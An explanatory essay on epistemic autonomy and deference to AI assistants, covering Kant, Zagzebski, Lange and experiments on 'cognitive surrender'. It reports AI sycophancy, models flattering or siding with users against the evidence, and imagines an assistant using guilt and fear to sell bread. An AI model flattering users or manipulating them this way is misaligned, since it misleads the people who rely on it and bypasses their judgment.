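# Epistemic autonomy and the effect of AI assistants on independent human judgment

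## What is epistemic autonomy, and does relying on others destroy it?

Epistemic autonomy is the ideal of governing one's beliefs by one's own reasons. ("Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief.) It is the intellectual counterpart of personal autonomy, the ideal of running one's own life, and teachers appeal to it when they tell students to think for themselves. Philosophers roughly agree on this much, but they disagree about how far an autonomous person may believe things on someone else's word. The question matters more in practice now that anyone can ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT for a verdict on almost anything.

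This puzzle is older than AI assistants. The University of Oxford's *Epistemic Autonomy* project, led by the philosophers Neil Levy and J. Adam Carter, illustrates it with doctors and mechanics, whose judgment we accept because they know more than we do, even though we also want to govern ourselves.

Suppose a patient named Ruth has felt tired for a year. Her doctor orders a blood test and a biopsy, then tells her that she has coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten, and must give up ordinary bread for life. Ruth can't interpret a biopsy, and bread has never seemed to make her ill. She could spend a month reading medical websites, and her opinion would probably still be worse than the doctor's. Should she believe the diagnosis, and if she does, is the belief still her own?

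Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, describes a conflict between autonomy and the love of truth. Someone else is better placed to answer nearly any question a person has. In one of his examples, Luna learns the chemical formula of caffeine from a chemist friend. If she tried to work it out herself, she would probably get the measurements wrong and give up a true belief. Still, a life of handing nearly all one's questions to others seems defective, even when the motive is a desire to be right.

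Matheson distinguishes dependence from mere deference. Deference means believing or doing something because another source says so, without judging the matter oneself. A student who gets her evidence from a teacher, and learns from the teacher how to weigh it, depends heavily on the teacher but still deliberates. Ruth can't deliberate much about a biopsy, but she can deliberate about whom to trust on biopsies. Much of the modern dispute is about whether judging well whom to trust is enough for epistemic autonomy.

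### What Kant asked for

The classic text in favour of thinking for oneself is Kant's short 1784 essay *What is Enlightenment?* Kant defined enlightenment as a person's release from "self-incurred tutelage", where tutelage is the inability to use one's understanding without direction from someone else. It is self-incurred when people have the intelligence to think for themselves but lack the courage. Kant thought laziness and cowardice keep most people in this state because it is so comfortable to let a book understand for them, a pastor be their conscience and a physician decide their diet, as long as they can pay.

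Fleischacker (2015) argues in *Kant's Enlightenment* that Kant asks only that a person stand ready to question her authorities. Kant therefore wouldn't condemn Ruth just for letting her doctor decide her diet, as a literal reading suggests. But she must trust her own understanding enough to say, in some cases, that a doctor is a charlatan, and must blame herself as well as the doctor if she stays with one. Fleischacker also points out that Kant is more concerned with the pastor than with the physician. Prussian intellectuals feared that the heir to Frederick the Great would suppress open discussion of religion, and Kant held that religion offers no scientific knowledge for an expert to pass on. A doctor interpreting blood tests does have such knowledge.

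Relying on a doctor still leaves some decisions to the patient. A doctor may know what gluten does to Ruth's gut, but how much pleasure or convenience Ruth will trade for her health is a question of value. Fleischacker considers it immature to push that decision, or the blame for it, onto the doctor. The University of Oxford project similarly suggests that taking an expert's word that vaccines are safe is much less troubling than taking an expert's word that the individual's welfare should give way to the community's.

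Kant does rule out giving up one's judgment for good. A person may postpone enlightenment for a short time in something he ought to know, but may not renounce it. For the same reason, Kant declared void any oath by which a body of clergy binds itself to an unchangeable creed. He tolerated obedience, however. An army officer must carry out orders, a citizen must pay taxes and a clergyman must preach his church's doctrine. Kant called this the "private" use of reason, meaning its use within an office. The same people must be free to criticise those orders, taxes and doctrines in print, as scholars addressing the public. By that rule, a hospital doctor could follow a protocol on the ward and criticise it in a journal.

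So Ruth may provisionally believe her doctor. Kant gives her less help with knowing when to ask questions, which she may not be able to tell if she can't assess biopsies.

### Fricker and Foley on why self-reliance fails

In its strongest form, epistemic autonomy would require a person to take nobody's word for anything and accept only what she has found out with her own faculties. Elizabeth Fricker, a philosopher who works on testimony (beliefs we get by being told), described such a person in 2006. She judged that any human who tried to live that way would be "either paranoid, or severely cognitively lacking, or deeply rationally incoherent", a line Matheson and Lougheed quote in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on epistemic autonomy. Because a person has limited time and ability, she would find out very little on her own.

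Coady (2014), in *Communal and Institutional Trust*, adds that the project would fail even with unlimited time. A sceptic about testimony who relied only on witnesses he had checked for himself would still need other people's unchecked observations to do the checking. If Ruth looked up her doctor's record, for instance, she would be reading somebody's report of it.

Fricker holds instead that one may defer to a speaker whom one recognises as better placed to know. This recognition matters because a speaker can lie, make a mistake or express herself badly, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls the Vulnerability Problem. In a later chapter on religious belief, Fricker (2014) holds that rationality requires believers to assess the credentials of those they trust. Ruth can partly assess her doctor, who has a licence and no obvious motive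 to invent a disease. But if she goes on to check the credentials of the people who issued the licence, she will have to stop somewhere and simply trust.

Richard Foley, another epistemologist, starts with the trust that everyone has to place in themselves. I can't show that my memory and reasoning are reliable without using them, and Coady lists Foley among the philosophers who have recognised this circularity. Even a self-reliant thinker therefore trusts his own faculties without having independently checked them. Foley argues that this self-trust commits the thinker to some trust in others, since their faculties resemble his and many of his opinions came from them. If he dismissed everyone else as unreliable, he would cast doubt on himself too.

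This means Ruth has some reason to believe what the doctor says before she has looked at any certificates. It doesn't yet mean she should put the doctor's judgment above her own.

### Zagzebski's argument from self-trust to authority

Linda Zagzebski, a philosopher at the University of Oklahoma, goes that far. Her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* defends believing things on authority, including the teaching authority of the Catholic Church, to readers who accept the modern value of autonomy. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) restates the argument and answers objections, and Baril's review of the book, also titled *Epistemic Authority*, carefully sets out the argument's steps. The argument runs roughly as follows.

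1. Nobody can establish that her own faculties are reliable without relying on them.
2. Being rational means doing a better job of what we do naturally. One thing we do naturally is resolve dissonance, the felt conflict among our beliefs, feelings and actions. Trusting our faculties after reflection leaves less dissonance than any other response to the circle, so self-trust is rational.
3. Other people have faculties like mine, and I should treat like cases alike. Another person's believing something therefore always gives me some reason to believe it, and a stronger reason if she is conscientious, meaning that she uses her faculties as well as she can to get the truth.
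4. Some of these people are, by my own conscientious judgment, more likely than I am to be right about a given subject. On that subject I should believe what they believe instead of working it out myself.
5. Conscientious reflection is what self-government consists in. Since it leads to belief on authority, belief on authority follows from autonomy.

An epistemic authority is a source whose judgment on a subject a person has good reason to put above her own. Zagzebski's account of how to treat such a source is the most disputed part of the theory. Her preemption thesis holds that an authority's belief is a reason that *replaces* a person's other reasons on the question, rather than being added to them. On this view, once an authority has judged whether Ruth has coeliac disease, her observation that bread never bothered her gets no weight on that question.

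Zagzebski models her account of authority over belief on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Raz held that the normal way to show that someone has authority over me is to show that I will do better, by the reasons I already have, if I follow her directives than if I try to act on those reasons directly. Zagzebski offers two versions for belief. In the first, another person's belief has authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by adopting it than by figuring things out myself. In the second, it has authority if I conscientiously judge that adopting it is more likely to give me a belief that survives my own future reflection.

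Zagzebski borrows an argument from Raz about track records to support replacing one's own reasons with an expert's judgment rather than weighing them all together. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the doctor gives the right yes-or-no answer in 90 of 100 cases like Ruth's. A patient overrules her in 10 of them, on hunches unrelated to where the doctor goes wrong. On average, the doctor was right in nine of those ten, so the patient loses nine correct answers and gains one, ending with 82 instead of 90. Overruling the doctor improves the patient's results only if more than half of the overruled answers are wrong. A patient could achieve that if she knew the lab had mixed up two samples, but probably not if she overruled the doctor because she likes bread.

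Arnon Keren, who accepts preemption, doubts this defence of it. An investor must sell or hold, but a believer can also suspend judgment. Doing so is never the best result, but it avoids the worst one, so perhaps Ruth should suspend judgment in some cases where she and the doctor disagree. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too. A good doctor will sometimes say that the tests are inconclusive, and Ruth does best by believing or withholding judgment as the doctor advises. Zagzebski concedes that someone who cares more about avoiding error than about finding the truth could reasonably withhold judgment more often. Suspending judgment helps Ruth less than it seems to, though, because she still has to decide what to eat tonight.

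Trent Dougherty doubts that anyone can set aside reasons she already has, and Zagzebski agrees that the psychology needs investigation. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, a later reply to other reviewers, Zagzebski (2017) says the demand is milder than it first sounds, because preempted reasons stop counting only on the question where the authority has authority. Ruth's history with bread can still be a reason to mention it at the next appointment. If a person still can't preempt her reasons, Zagzebski says, she is unable to be rational in that case.

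The foundations look shakier to methodical critics than the track-record argument does. Baril targets the move from self-trust to trust in others. Suppose you trust yourself because someone will give you a cupcake if you do, and Joe has faculties just like yours. You have no reason to trust Joe, because nobody is offering a cupcake for that. Nor do you have a reason to trust him if you trust yourself only to avoid dissonance. Zagzebski does hold that self-trust is more basic than a reward, because nothing would count as evidence for us without it. But Baril replies in a note that if you trust yourself because you can't help it, that necessity doesn't extend to Joe either. This objection seems right, but its effect is limited, because Ruth's grounds for thinking that her doctor outperforms her on coeliac disease don't depend on a general duty to trust strangers.

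Harmony may also be a poor guide to truth. Four reviewers of the book, including Matheson, described a father who cannot accept overwhelming evidence that his son has died in a war. He could restore his inner harmony by dropping everything that conflicts with his hope. Zagzebski answers that he would have to keep inventing reasons why sources he always trusted have gone wrong, and that someone who protects a belief no matter what is not trying to find the truth. Her answer works, but it relies more on the aim of truth than on harmony.

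### Authorities with something to protect

Authority can belong to communities and institutions as well as to individuals. A doctor, for example, belongs to a hospital, which has a reputation and lawyers. Zagzebski argues that my community's authority is justified if believing what "We" believe will survive my reflection better than what I would come to believe on my own. If the community's record becomes bad enough, I should move to another or build a new one. Coady also rejects self-reliance, but he thinks Zagzebski puts "too much trust in trust" when the authority belongs to communities and institutions.

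Coady, himself a Catholic, replies that membership rarely works like that. He cites a 2011 compilation of survey findings in which 83 percent of sexually active Catholic women who attended church at least weekly used a form of contraception that the Vatican bans. These women stayed in the Church without deferring to it on contraception. They also belonged to other communities, with other authorities. Institutions also hold power, which tempts their officials to save face. Coady's most serious example is the clerical sexual abuse of children. Church authorities concealed the abuse and lied about it, and parents' excessive trust helped the abusers. He recommends selective mistrust, like the caution people already apply to estate agents.

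Zagzebski accepts much of this. A church member may stay even after concluding that her church is no more likely than she is to be right about a particular teaching, though reaching such conclusions often will wear down her general trust in it. Zagzebski also grants that when powerful people lead a community's reflection on itself, they are strongly biased towards keeping their power. In her 2017 reply, she adds that it is usually outsiders who reveal a community's prejudices, so the community needs reasons before it dismisses how others see it.

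The formula still holds because it always applied to a particular subject and depended on the believer's own judgment. But Coady shows that it is most easily corrupted through the believer's evidence about who is reliable. Ruth should let her doctor's view replace her own reasons if the doctor is more reliable than she is, but some of her evidence about that comes from the hospital. A second opinion from a different hospital would therefore do more for her autonomy than another month of reading on her own.

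### Being able to answer for a belief

Tanesini, in *Intellectual Autonomy and Its Vices*, proposes a test that Ruth can apply without settling any of this. A person holds a belief autonomously if she is answerable for it, meaning she can weigh reasons for and against it and consider alternatives. A guru's indoctrinated follower may recite plenty of reasons for the guru's teachings, but he fails the test because he can no longer consider that the guru might be wrong. Someone who believes a claim only because another person said it can pass, provided she could consider reasons not to trust that person. Ruth can therefore pass without doubting her doctor, as long as she is capable of doubt.

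Tanesini presents this view as a rival to Zagzebski's in two respects. It requires people to respond to reasons but not to reflect on their own beliefs, and it doesn't define reasons through inner harmony, which Tanesini, citing Fricker, notes that a wishful thinker might achieve. Zagzebski's replies bring the views closer, since she says that a rational person seldom needs to ask herself whether her beliefs will survive reflection. The two views may even be compatible, because if preempted reasons stay available, Ruth can let the doctor's word settle the diagnosis and still be answerable for that decision.

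Being answerable for a decision doesn't make it a good one. In Tanesini's example, a sailor who sets off without checking the forecast is answerable for a poor decision. She argues that autonomy has epistemic value even though it permits shoddy thinking, because it qualifies a person to be an informant, someone who can vouch for what she says, rather than a mere source of information. A student who arrives late and covered in sweat is only a source of the information that he has been running, because he hasn't told anyone.

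To inform others, a person also needs them to accept that she can answer for her beliefs. Ruth needs this from her doctor when she says that she is exhausted. The doctor can take her word for it, or can record the complaint as another symptom and give her judgment no weight. Tanesini argues that people who regularly get the second treatment lose confidence in their own judgment and may stop forming reasons of their own. She connects this with social oppression, which tends to make subordinated people servile and timid, and privileged people arrogant.

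Philosophers disagree about how deep this social element goes. Tanesini thinks that a thinker with no contact with anyone could be autonomous, answerable only to herself, though her autonomy would have lost its epistemic point. Matheson calls autonomous deliberation essentially relational because it involves seeing oneself as accountable to others. Catherine Elgin's *Epistemic Ecology* (2025), as New Books Network summarises it, treats autonomy and interdependence as reinforcing each other, because individuals correct themselves by communal standards and also contribute to those standards. Carter and Levy argue in *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others* (October 2026) that any autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people, tools and technology. In *Against Intellectual Autonomy* (2023), Levy had even called the word "autonomy" a misleading label for what is really skill at thinking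 with others.

This disagreement is partly about the word "autonomy", but it is also about what a dismissive doctor does to Ruth. If autonomy includes having standing among other knowers, he damages hers immediately. On Tanesini's view, he first makes her autonomy useless and erodes it only over time.

### Autonomy in degrees

None of these accounts implies that relying on others destroys autonomy, and each describes something that Ruth can have more or less of. In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) suggest that epistemic autonomy consists of four typical features, all of which come in degrees: figuring things out oneself, trusting others with good reason, forming beliefs without bypassing one's own cognitive competences, and believing conscientiously. Ruth scores low on the first and can score well on the other three, so describing her autonomy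 by degrees seems better than a simple yes or no.

Suppose that she types her test results into an AI assistant. This could affect all four features, and not always for the worse. If she copies its verdict, she figures out even less than before, but asking it to explain what the antibodies indicate may let her follow reasoning that her doctor had no time to go through. It is harder for her to have good reason to trust the assistant than to trust the doctor, because its workings are opaque and it has no licence she can rely on. It is also disputed whether an AI can be an authority at all. If the assistant influenced her without engaging her reasoning, which is one rough definition of manipulation, it would bypass her competences. A fluent answer within seconds could also affect her conscientiousness, either by ending an inquiry that she would otherwise have pursued or by raising a question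 that leads her to seek a second opinion.

Which of these happens depends a good deal on the user. Bracker and van Woudenberg imagine Agnes, who writes with the help of Grammarly, a program that corrects prose. She has minimal autonomy in using it at age nine, but a high degree as a professional editor, because by then she is competent to judge the corrections. They also describe "autonomy self-deception", in which a person becomes dependent while keeping up an illusion of competence. If that is common, people's reports of how independently they think are a poor measure of it. A better measure would be what Agnes can still write without the program.

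## When is it reasonable to defer to an AI, and do people defer well?

Suppose an AI assistant tells Ruth that her antibody results don't support coeliac disease, while her doctor says they do. She wants to believe the source with more expertise on the disease, but she lacks the knowledge to judge directly which one that is. Philosophers call this the novice-expert problem.

John Hardwig argued in 1985 that experts themselves are often in Ruth's position. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for the whole of it. He concluded that deferring can be more rational than thinking a question through yourself, and that such trust is always partly blind, because a layperson can't inspect the expert's reasons. Alvin Goldman argued in 2001 that a novice can do somewhat better than blind trust. He listed five clues: the arguments that rival experts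 give, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials and outside assessments, any stake they have in the answer, and their track records.

### Goldman's clues and the chatbot

Most of these clues get weaker when one of the experts is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Arguments become a much weaker clue because a model can produce a fluent case for nearly any conclusion. Many models also generate a "chain of thought", text that looks like reasoning, before the final answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this text may not reflect the process that produced the answer, and that users often see only a summary of it. They also cite evidence that an explanation can raise trust even when its content is random. Such an explanation can still contain a sound argument, though. If the assistant points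 out that a number on Ruth's printout is below the laboratory's cut-off, she can check the number herself.

Goldman suggested that a novice who can't follow the arguments might still watch how each expert handles objections. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, ran a similar test on 14 models. In 2,310 scenarios, on subjects from health to history, they challenged the models with ready-made objections such as "That's baseless", which contained no new evidence. The models kept their original claim in 65 percent of replies, but apologised to the user, praised her or otherwise sided with her in 85 percent. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8 percent of replies, and a small DeepSeek model from 2024 did so in 40 percent. So when an assistant backs down, that may mainly reflect which model the novice is using. In health advice, the models deferred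 to someone else in 57 percent of replies, often by recommending a doctor, which would put Ruth back where she started.

Agreement among experts counts for less if they aren't independent, as Goldman stressed. Getting the same answer in ten chats with one assistant is little better evidence than getting it once, and a rival company's model may share the assistant's mistakes if it was trained on much the same text. AI assistants also have few credentials, though developers and outside testers publish scores on standard tests. Lack and colleagues cite a systematic review of studies claiming that AI had outperformed clinicians, which found that only a tiny share had a design that could support the claim. Those studies mostly tested an earlier generation of AI than today's chatbots, but the finding is a reason to ask how testers obtained a score.

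An AI has no career to protect, and Benjamin Lange, a philosopher in Munich whose account of deference comes up below, counts freedom from social and economic pressure among an AI's attractions. This seems too generous to commercial chatbots, whose developers want users to come back. Alnasser and colleagues cite research that traces sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate, partly to the human preferences used in training.

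Track record is the test of expertise that carries over best to AI. People already judge machines this way. As Lack and colleagues point out, the owner of a washing machine that keeps underestimating its finishing time soon learns to ignore the display. A chatbot is harder to judge because its reliability varies across the many subjects it covers, and the developer may replace the model next month. Ruth could test her assistant on questions whose answers she will later find out, but fifty good recipes would be little evidence that it is reliable about antibodies.

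### Is a chatbot's answer testimony?

Goldman's clues help a novice decide whether to trust someone's testimony, but some philosophers deny that a machine can give testimony at all. The dispute depends on the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction, which Tanesini also uses, between informants, who vouch for what they say, and mere sources of information.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, put chatbots in the second group or lower. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it with reasons and acting accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't try to grab a favourite toy and flee, doesn't understand what he has committed himself to. They argue that a machine can't assert anything either, because nobody can hold it responsible for its outputs, and that those outputs give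 people reasons for belief only where a human accepts responsibility for them. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 thesis, raises a related doubt. Philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, and current AI systems probably have none.

Rico Hauswald would change the definition of authority instead. Mizrahi (2025) quotes his functional account in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* in order to attack it. On that account, deferring to a language model means treating its outputs as strong enough indicators of truth to justify adopting the beliefs they suggest. The outputs qualify if they are reliably related to the facts, whether or not the model believes or understands anything.

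Mizrahi objects that language models are "bullshit machines", in the philosophers' sense that they produce talk without regard for truth, and that they can't be accountable for what they produce. Hauswald's reply, in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, is titled "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" It's a good question. Indifference to truth is a bad sign in a human speaker because it usually makes him unreliable, but people can measure a machine's reliability. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) object from virtue epistemology, which ties knowledge to a thinker's intellectual abilities and character. They hold that accurate prediction isn't genuine expertise, and allow AI at most a weak kind of authority in certain contexts.

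Hauswald seems to be right on the narrow question of evidence. A thermometer's reading is a reason to believe that the room is cold, even though it isn't testimony. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that a manufacturer takes responsibility for the thermometer, but if the manufacturer went bankrupt, the readings would still be evidence as long as they matched those of other thermometers.

When Ruth relies on a chatbot, she loses the protection of accountability. Her doctor can lose his licence for a careless diagnosis, which gives him a motive to be careful and Ruth a reason to trust him before she knows his record. With the chatbot, she has to rely much more on its track record.

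### Lange's case against replacing one's own reasons

If some AI systems do qualify as authorities, the next question is how much weight to give their outputs. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) starts by applying Zagzebski's preemption thesis to machines. This view, "AI preemptionism", holds that the output of a recognised artificial authority should replace the user's own reasons on the question. The argument from track records supports preemption for AI just as it does for a doctor.

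Lange thinks that three old objections to preemption are more serious when the authority is an AI. First, an authority may have missed something the novice knows, and users may assume that a system with an impressive record and hidden workings has already considered everything. Second, preemption can trap people in a corrupt community whose authorities they have learned to trust. Lange argues that this trap may be harder to notice with AI, because algorithms help decide what users see and the systems show no hesitation or self-doubt. Third, preemption requires people to give up the grounds for their beliefs. A human expert can usually offer other grounds in exchange, but a doctor who defers to an unexplained machine diagnosis is left with no grounds for it.

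These objections apply more to an image classifier that outputs "malignant" than to a chatbot, which routinely hedges and gives reasons. The worry about chatbots should be that their hedges and reasons may be poor guides to whether the answer is right. Lack and colleagues argue this about displayed reasoning.

Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which the AI's output is one reason, often a weighty one, to be weighed with the user's others. The user defers by default but withholds or revisits deference on any of four grounds:

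- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

The fourth ground is the most useful one for Ruth. If she had given up bread for two months before her blood test, her antibodies could have fallen and made the result misleading. The assistant can't take that into account unless she mentions it. Lange allows a user with such a reason either to weigh it against the AI's output or to give it to the AI and ask again.

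In practice, Lange's rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests. When none of the four grounds applies, the user defers regardless of her hunches about bread. Zagzebski also lets the believer judge whether the authority is still trustworthy. The two views differ most when a user has relevant evidence of her own but no reason to doubt the AI in general. In that case, Lange's advice seems right.

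Lange concludes that few current systems meet the standard. A medical imaging tool can come close if it has a narrow task, has passed rigorous clinical trials and lets clinicians question odd results. A general assistant that answers questions on subjects as different as antibodies and tax law would have more difficulty meeting it.

### What it takes for overriding to pay

The same arithmetic applies to overruling an AI as to the patient who overruled her doctor on hunches, except that a user may choose better when to overrule. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a user overrules it on 10 and accepts the rest. If the AI was right on 6 of those 10, she makes 6 correct answers wrong and fixes 4 wrong ones, so she scores 88. If it was right on only 3, she scores 94. If it was right on 5, she scores 90, the same as if she had accepted every answer.

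The user who scores 88 is better at spotting errors than you would think from her score. Four of her 10 overrides caught errors, compared with an average of one for the patient's hunches, but she would still have done better by accepting every answer. It is even harder to improve on a more accurate AI by overriding it. If the AI gets 98 answers right, 10 overrides can fix at most 2 errors and must replace at least 8 correct answers, so the user can't score above 92.

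Overriding the AI therefore improves accuracy only if the user can tell where it errs. Lange's four grounds help to the extent that they identify answers that are more likely wrong than right. When a second source is as reliable as the AI and errs independently, and the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, each answer is equally likely to be right, so switching gains nothing on average. Ruth would do better to look for a third opinion, an option the calculation doesn't include.

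### Do people catch the AI's mistakes?

Psychologists studied this problem in pilots long before chatbots existed. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote about it in 1996 as automation bias. A pilot commits an error of omission if she misses a failing engine because no warning came on, and an error of commission if she shuts down a healthy engine in response to a warning, although her other instruments show nothing wrong.

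The most detailed recent experiments on chatbots are by Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports three preregistered studies with 1,372 participants in total. The studies used seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

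The survey page included a chat window running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model once used in ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others, at random, with a short rationale either way. Participants could consult or ignore it. In the first study, 238 people in a laboratory had the assistant and 121 did not. The third study, conducted online, tested whether money and feedback would make people more careful. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they were right.

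| Share of problems solved | Without AI | AI gave the right answer | AI gave a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People did much better with a correct assistant than with none, and worse with a faulty one. Payment and feedback raised every score, but people still scored much higher with right advice than with wrong advice. Shaw and Nave gave the payment and feedback together, so the study can't separate their effects. In the second study, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy, but the pattern remained.

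Press coverage focused instead on how often people accepted wrong AI answers, which Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reported as 80 percent of the time. In the first study, that figure covers only the problems on which participants opened the chat, which they did about half the time. They consulted the assistant and followed it on about 42 percent of all the problems where a wrong AI answer was available. Even this overstates the assistant's influence, because people tend to reach the same wrong answer unaided, and the group without AI missed 54 percent of the problems. The fairest measure of harm is the drop in accuracy of about 14 percentage points, from 45.8 percent without AI to 31.5 percent when a wrong AI answer was available.

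Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand a task to an outside aid but keep thinking about the result. The experiments clearly show over-reliance, which is accepting a system's output when it is wrong and the person could have known better. It is less clear whether participants stopped thinking, because Shaw and Nave count anyone who followed a wrong answer as surrendering, even if they read the rationale carefully and found it convincing.

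More troublingly, people in the first study who had the assistant rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it, and the ratings didn't fall significantly as the number of wrong answers grew. Participants were more likely to follow the AI's mistakes if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they scored higher on a short intelligence test.

The override rates also allow a rough answer to the question about the 100 problems. In the first study, participants who had opened the chat overrode 7.3 percent of the AI's right answers and 20.2 percent of its wrong ones. They could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, and because the AI was wrong about half the time, overriding it raised their scores overall. At the same rates, with an AI that is right on 90 of 100 problems, they would lose about 7 correct answers and fix at most 2 wrong ones,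 for a score of about 85. The paid group with feedback overrode 7.8 percent of right answers and 42.3 percent of wrong ones, which would give a score of at most about 87. Accepting every answer would give a higher score, 90.

This calculation is crude because people might override the AI less often once they noticed it was usually right. But it suggests that the same people can follow too many wrong answers and still overrule a good AI too often.

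A user who doubts both herself and the AI could also suspend judgment, the option Keren wanted to keep open. People may do this less often when an AI advises them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have a financial incentive to be accurate.

### What workers report about themselves

The Wharton participants solved puzzles for a few minutes. For ordinary work, journalists most often cite a survey by Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025). It collected 936 examples of AI use on the job from 319 knowledge workers, such as programmers and social workers, who used AI tools at least once a week. THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025) gives the main result accurately: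 workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, and workers with more confidence in their own skills reported more.

*People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025) claims more in its title than the survey showed. The article quotes the researchers' warning that automation can leave people's judgment "atrophied and unprepared", but that warning is about what may happen over time. The survey didn't test anyone's skill, and measuring a decline would require testing it at least twice.

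Self-reports would be weak evidence even for the smaller claim. Each worker rated her confidence and described how hard she had thought, both from memory, so her general attitude to AI could have influenced both answers. A worker who never noticed an error can't report having missed it. The Wharton confidence ratings show how poorly people may judge their own performance with an AI, and Bracker and van Woudenberg's "autonomy self-deception" would make such reports too favourable. The correlation may also arise because people trust the AI more on easy tasks, where it is usually right and careful checking would waste time.

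### If the AI knows better anyway

That innocent reading leads to a broader objection, that worry about deference is misplaced if an AI is more reliable than its user. Shaw and Nave themselves write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy. Their data partly support this objection. In the first study, people with the assistant scored about 51 percent, averaged across problems with right and wrong advice, while people without it scored 46 percent, even though the assistant was wrong about half the time. Participants also had no reason to suspect that the experimenters had made some of the advice wrong on purpose. If ChatGPT had usually solved such puzzles for them before, it was sensible to trust it again.

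So deferring to an AI is not always a failure. But the objection depends on people trusting an AI more when it is more reliable, and the experiments give some reason to doubt that they do. Feedback after each answer may have helped, but people rarely get it so quickly in everyday life. If Ruth's assistant wrongly tells her that bread is safe, she may not find out for months. She therefore needs evidence from outside the conversation that the assistant is reliable on coeliac disease, such as a trial in which clinicians compared its verdicts with confirmed diagnoses.

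Being more reliable than the user is also not enough to justify deferring to an assistant when better sources are available. The assistant is probably more reliable than Ruth about antibodies, but she also has a doctor who has seen the biopsy. Suppose the two disagree. If the assistant is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the doctor in 90, the assistant's being more reliable than Ruth is no reason for her to follow it over him. If the figures were reversed, she would have good reason to take the assistant's answer back to the clinic and ask for the biopsy to be read again.

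## When does an AI's influence become manipulation, and how strong is it?

So far Ruth has only had to decide how far to trust an assistant's answers. But people can also build an assistant to change her mind, and training can produce one that does so without anyone planning it. Suppose the company behind her assistant also sells gluten-free bread. The assistant could explain what her antibody level means. It could also claim that a single slice of ordinary bread will put her in hospital, remind her every evening that her children need a healthy mother, or wait until she is anxious and then mention cancer. Any of these might sell the bread, and might do her good if she really has coeliac disease, but only the explanation clearly leaves the judgment to her.

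Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a long report from the AI developer Google DeepMind, call that first approach rational persuasion. It means influencing people by appealing to their rational faculties, for instance by giving them reasons. They distinguish it from four other kinds of influence:

- Manipulation typically bypasses a person's rational capacities, by misrepresenting information or exploiting her biases.
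- Deception aims to give her a false belief.
- Coercion leaves her no acceptable alternative.
- Exploitation takes unfair advantage of her circumstances, as when an online casino offers free bets to gambling addicts who are about to log off.

These kinds overlap, and the report doesn't offer them as a final classification. Rational persuasion differs from manipulation because it respects a person's autonomy, which here means roughly their capacity as a competent rational actor. Manipulation fails to respect that capacity even when it benefits the person.

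Even rational persuasion can lead someone to do something that hurts her. Gabriel and colleagues also discuss choices such as becoming a parent, where a person can't know beforehand what the result will be like and may end up with different values. They cite the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi, who holds that people have a right to discover for themselves who they will become through such a choice. On that view, an assistant could wrong Ruth by arguing her into having a child, even with excellent reasons. This seems too strict as a general rule, since friends often argue about such choices, but an assistant, unlike a friend, is available to millions of people at any hour.

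### Bypassing, hiding, tricking and pressing

Philosophers don't agree on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

The first account fits subliminal advertising, at least as people commonly imagine it, but its standard is very hard to meet. The evening reminders could make Ruth feel guilty only if she thought about her children. A politician who quotes the Bible only so that religious voters will take him for one of them also relies on their ability to draw that inference, so he manipulates them through their reasoning.

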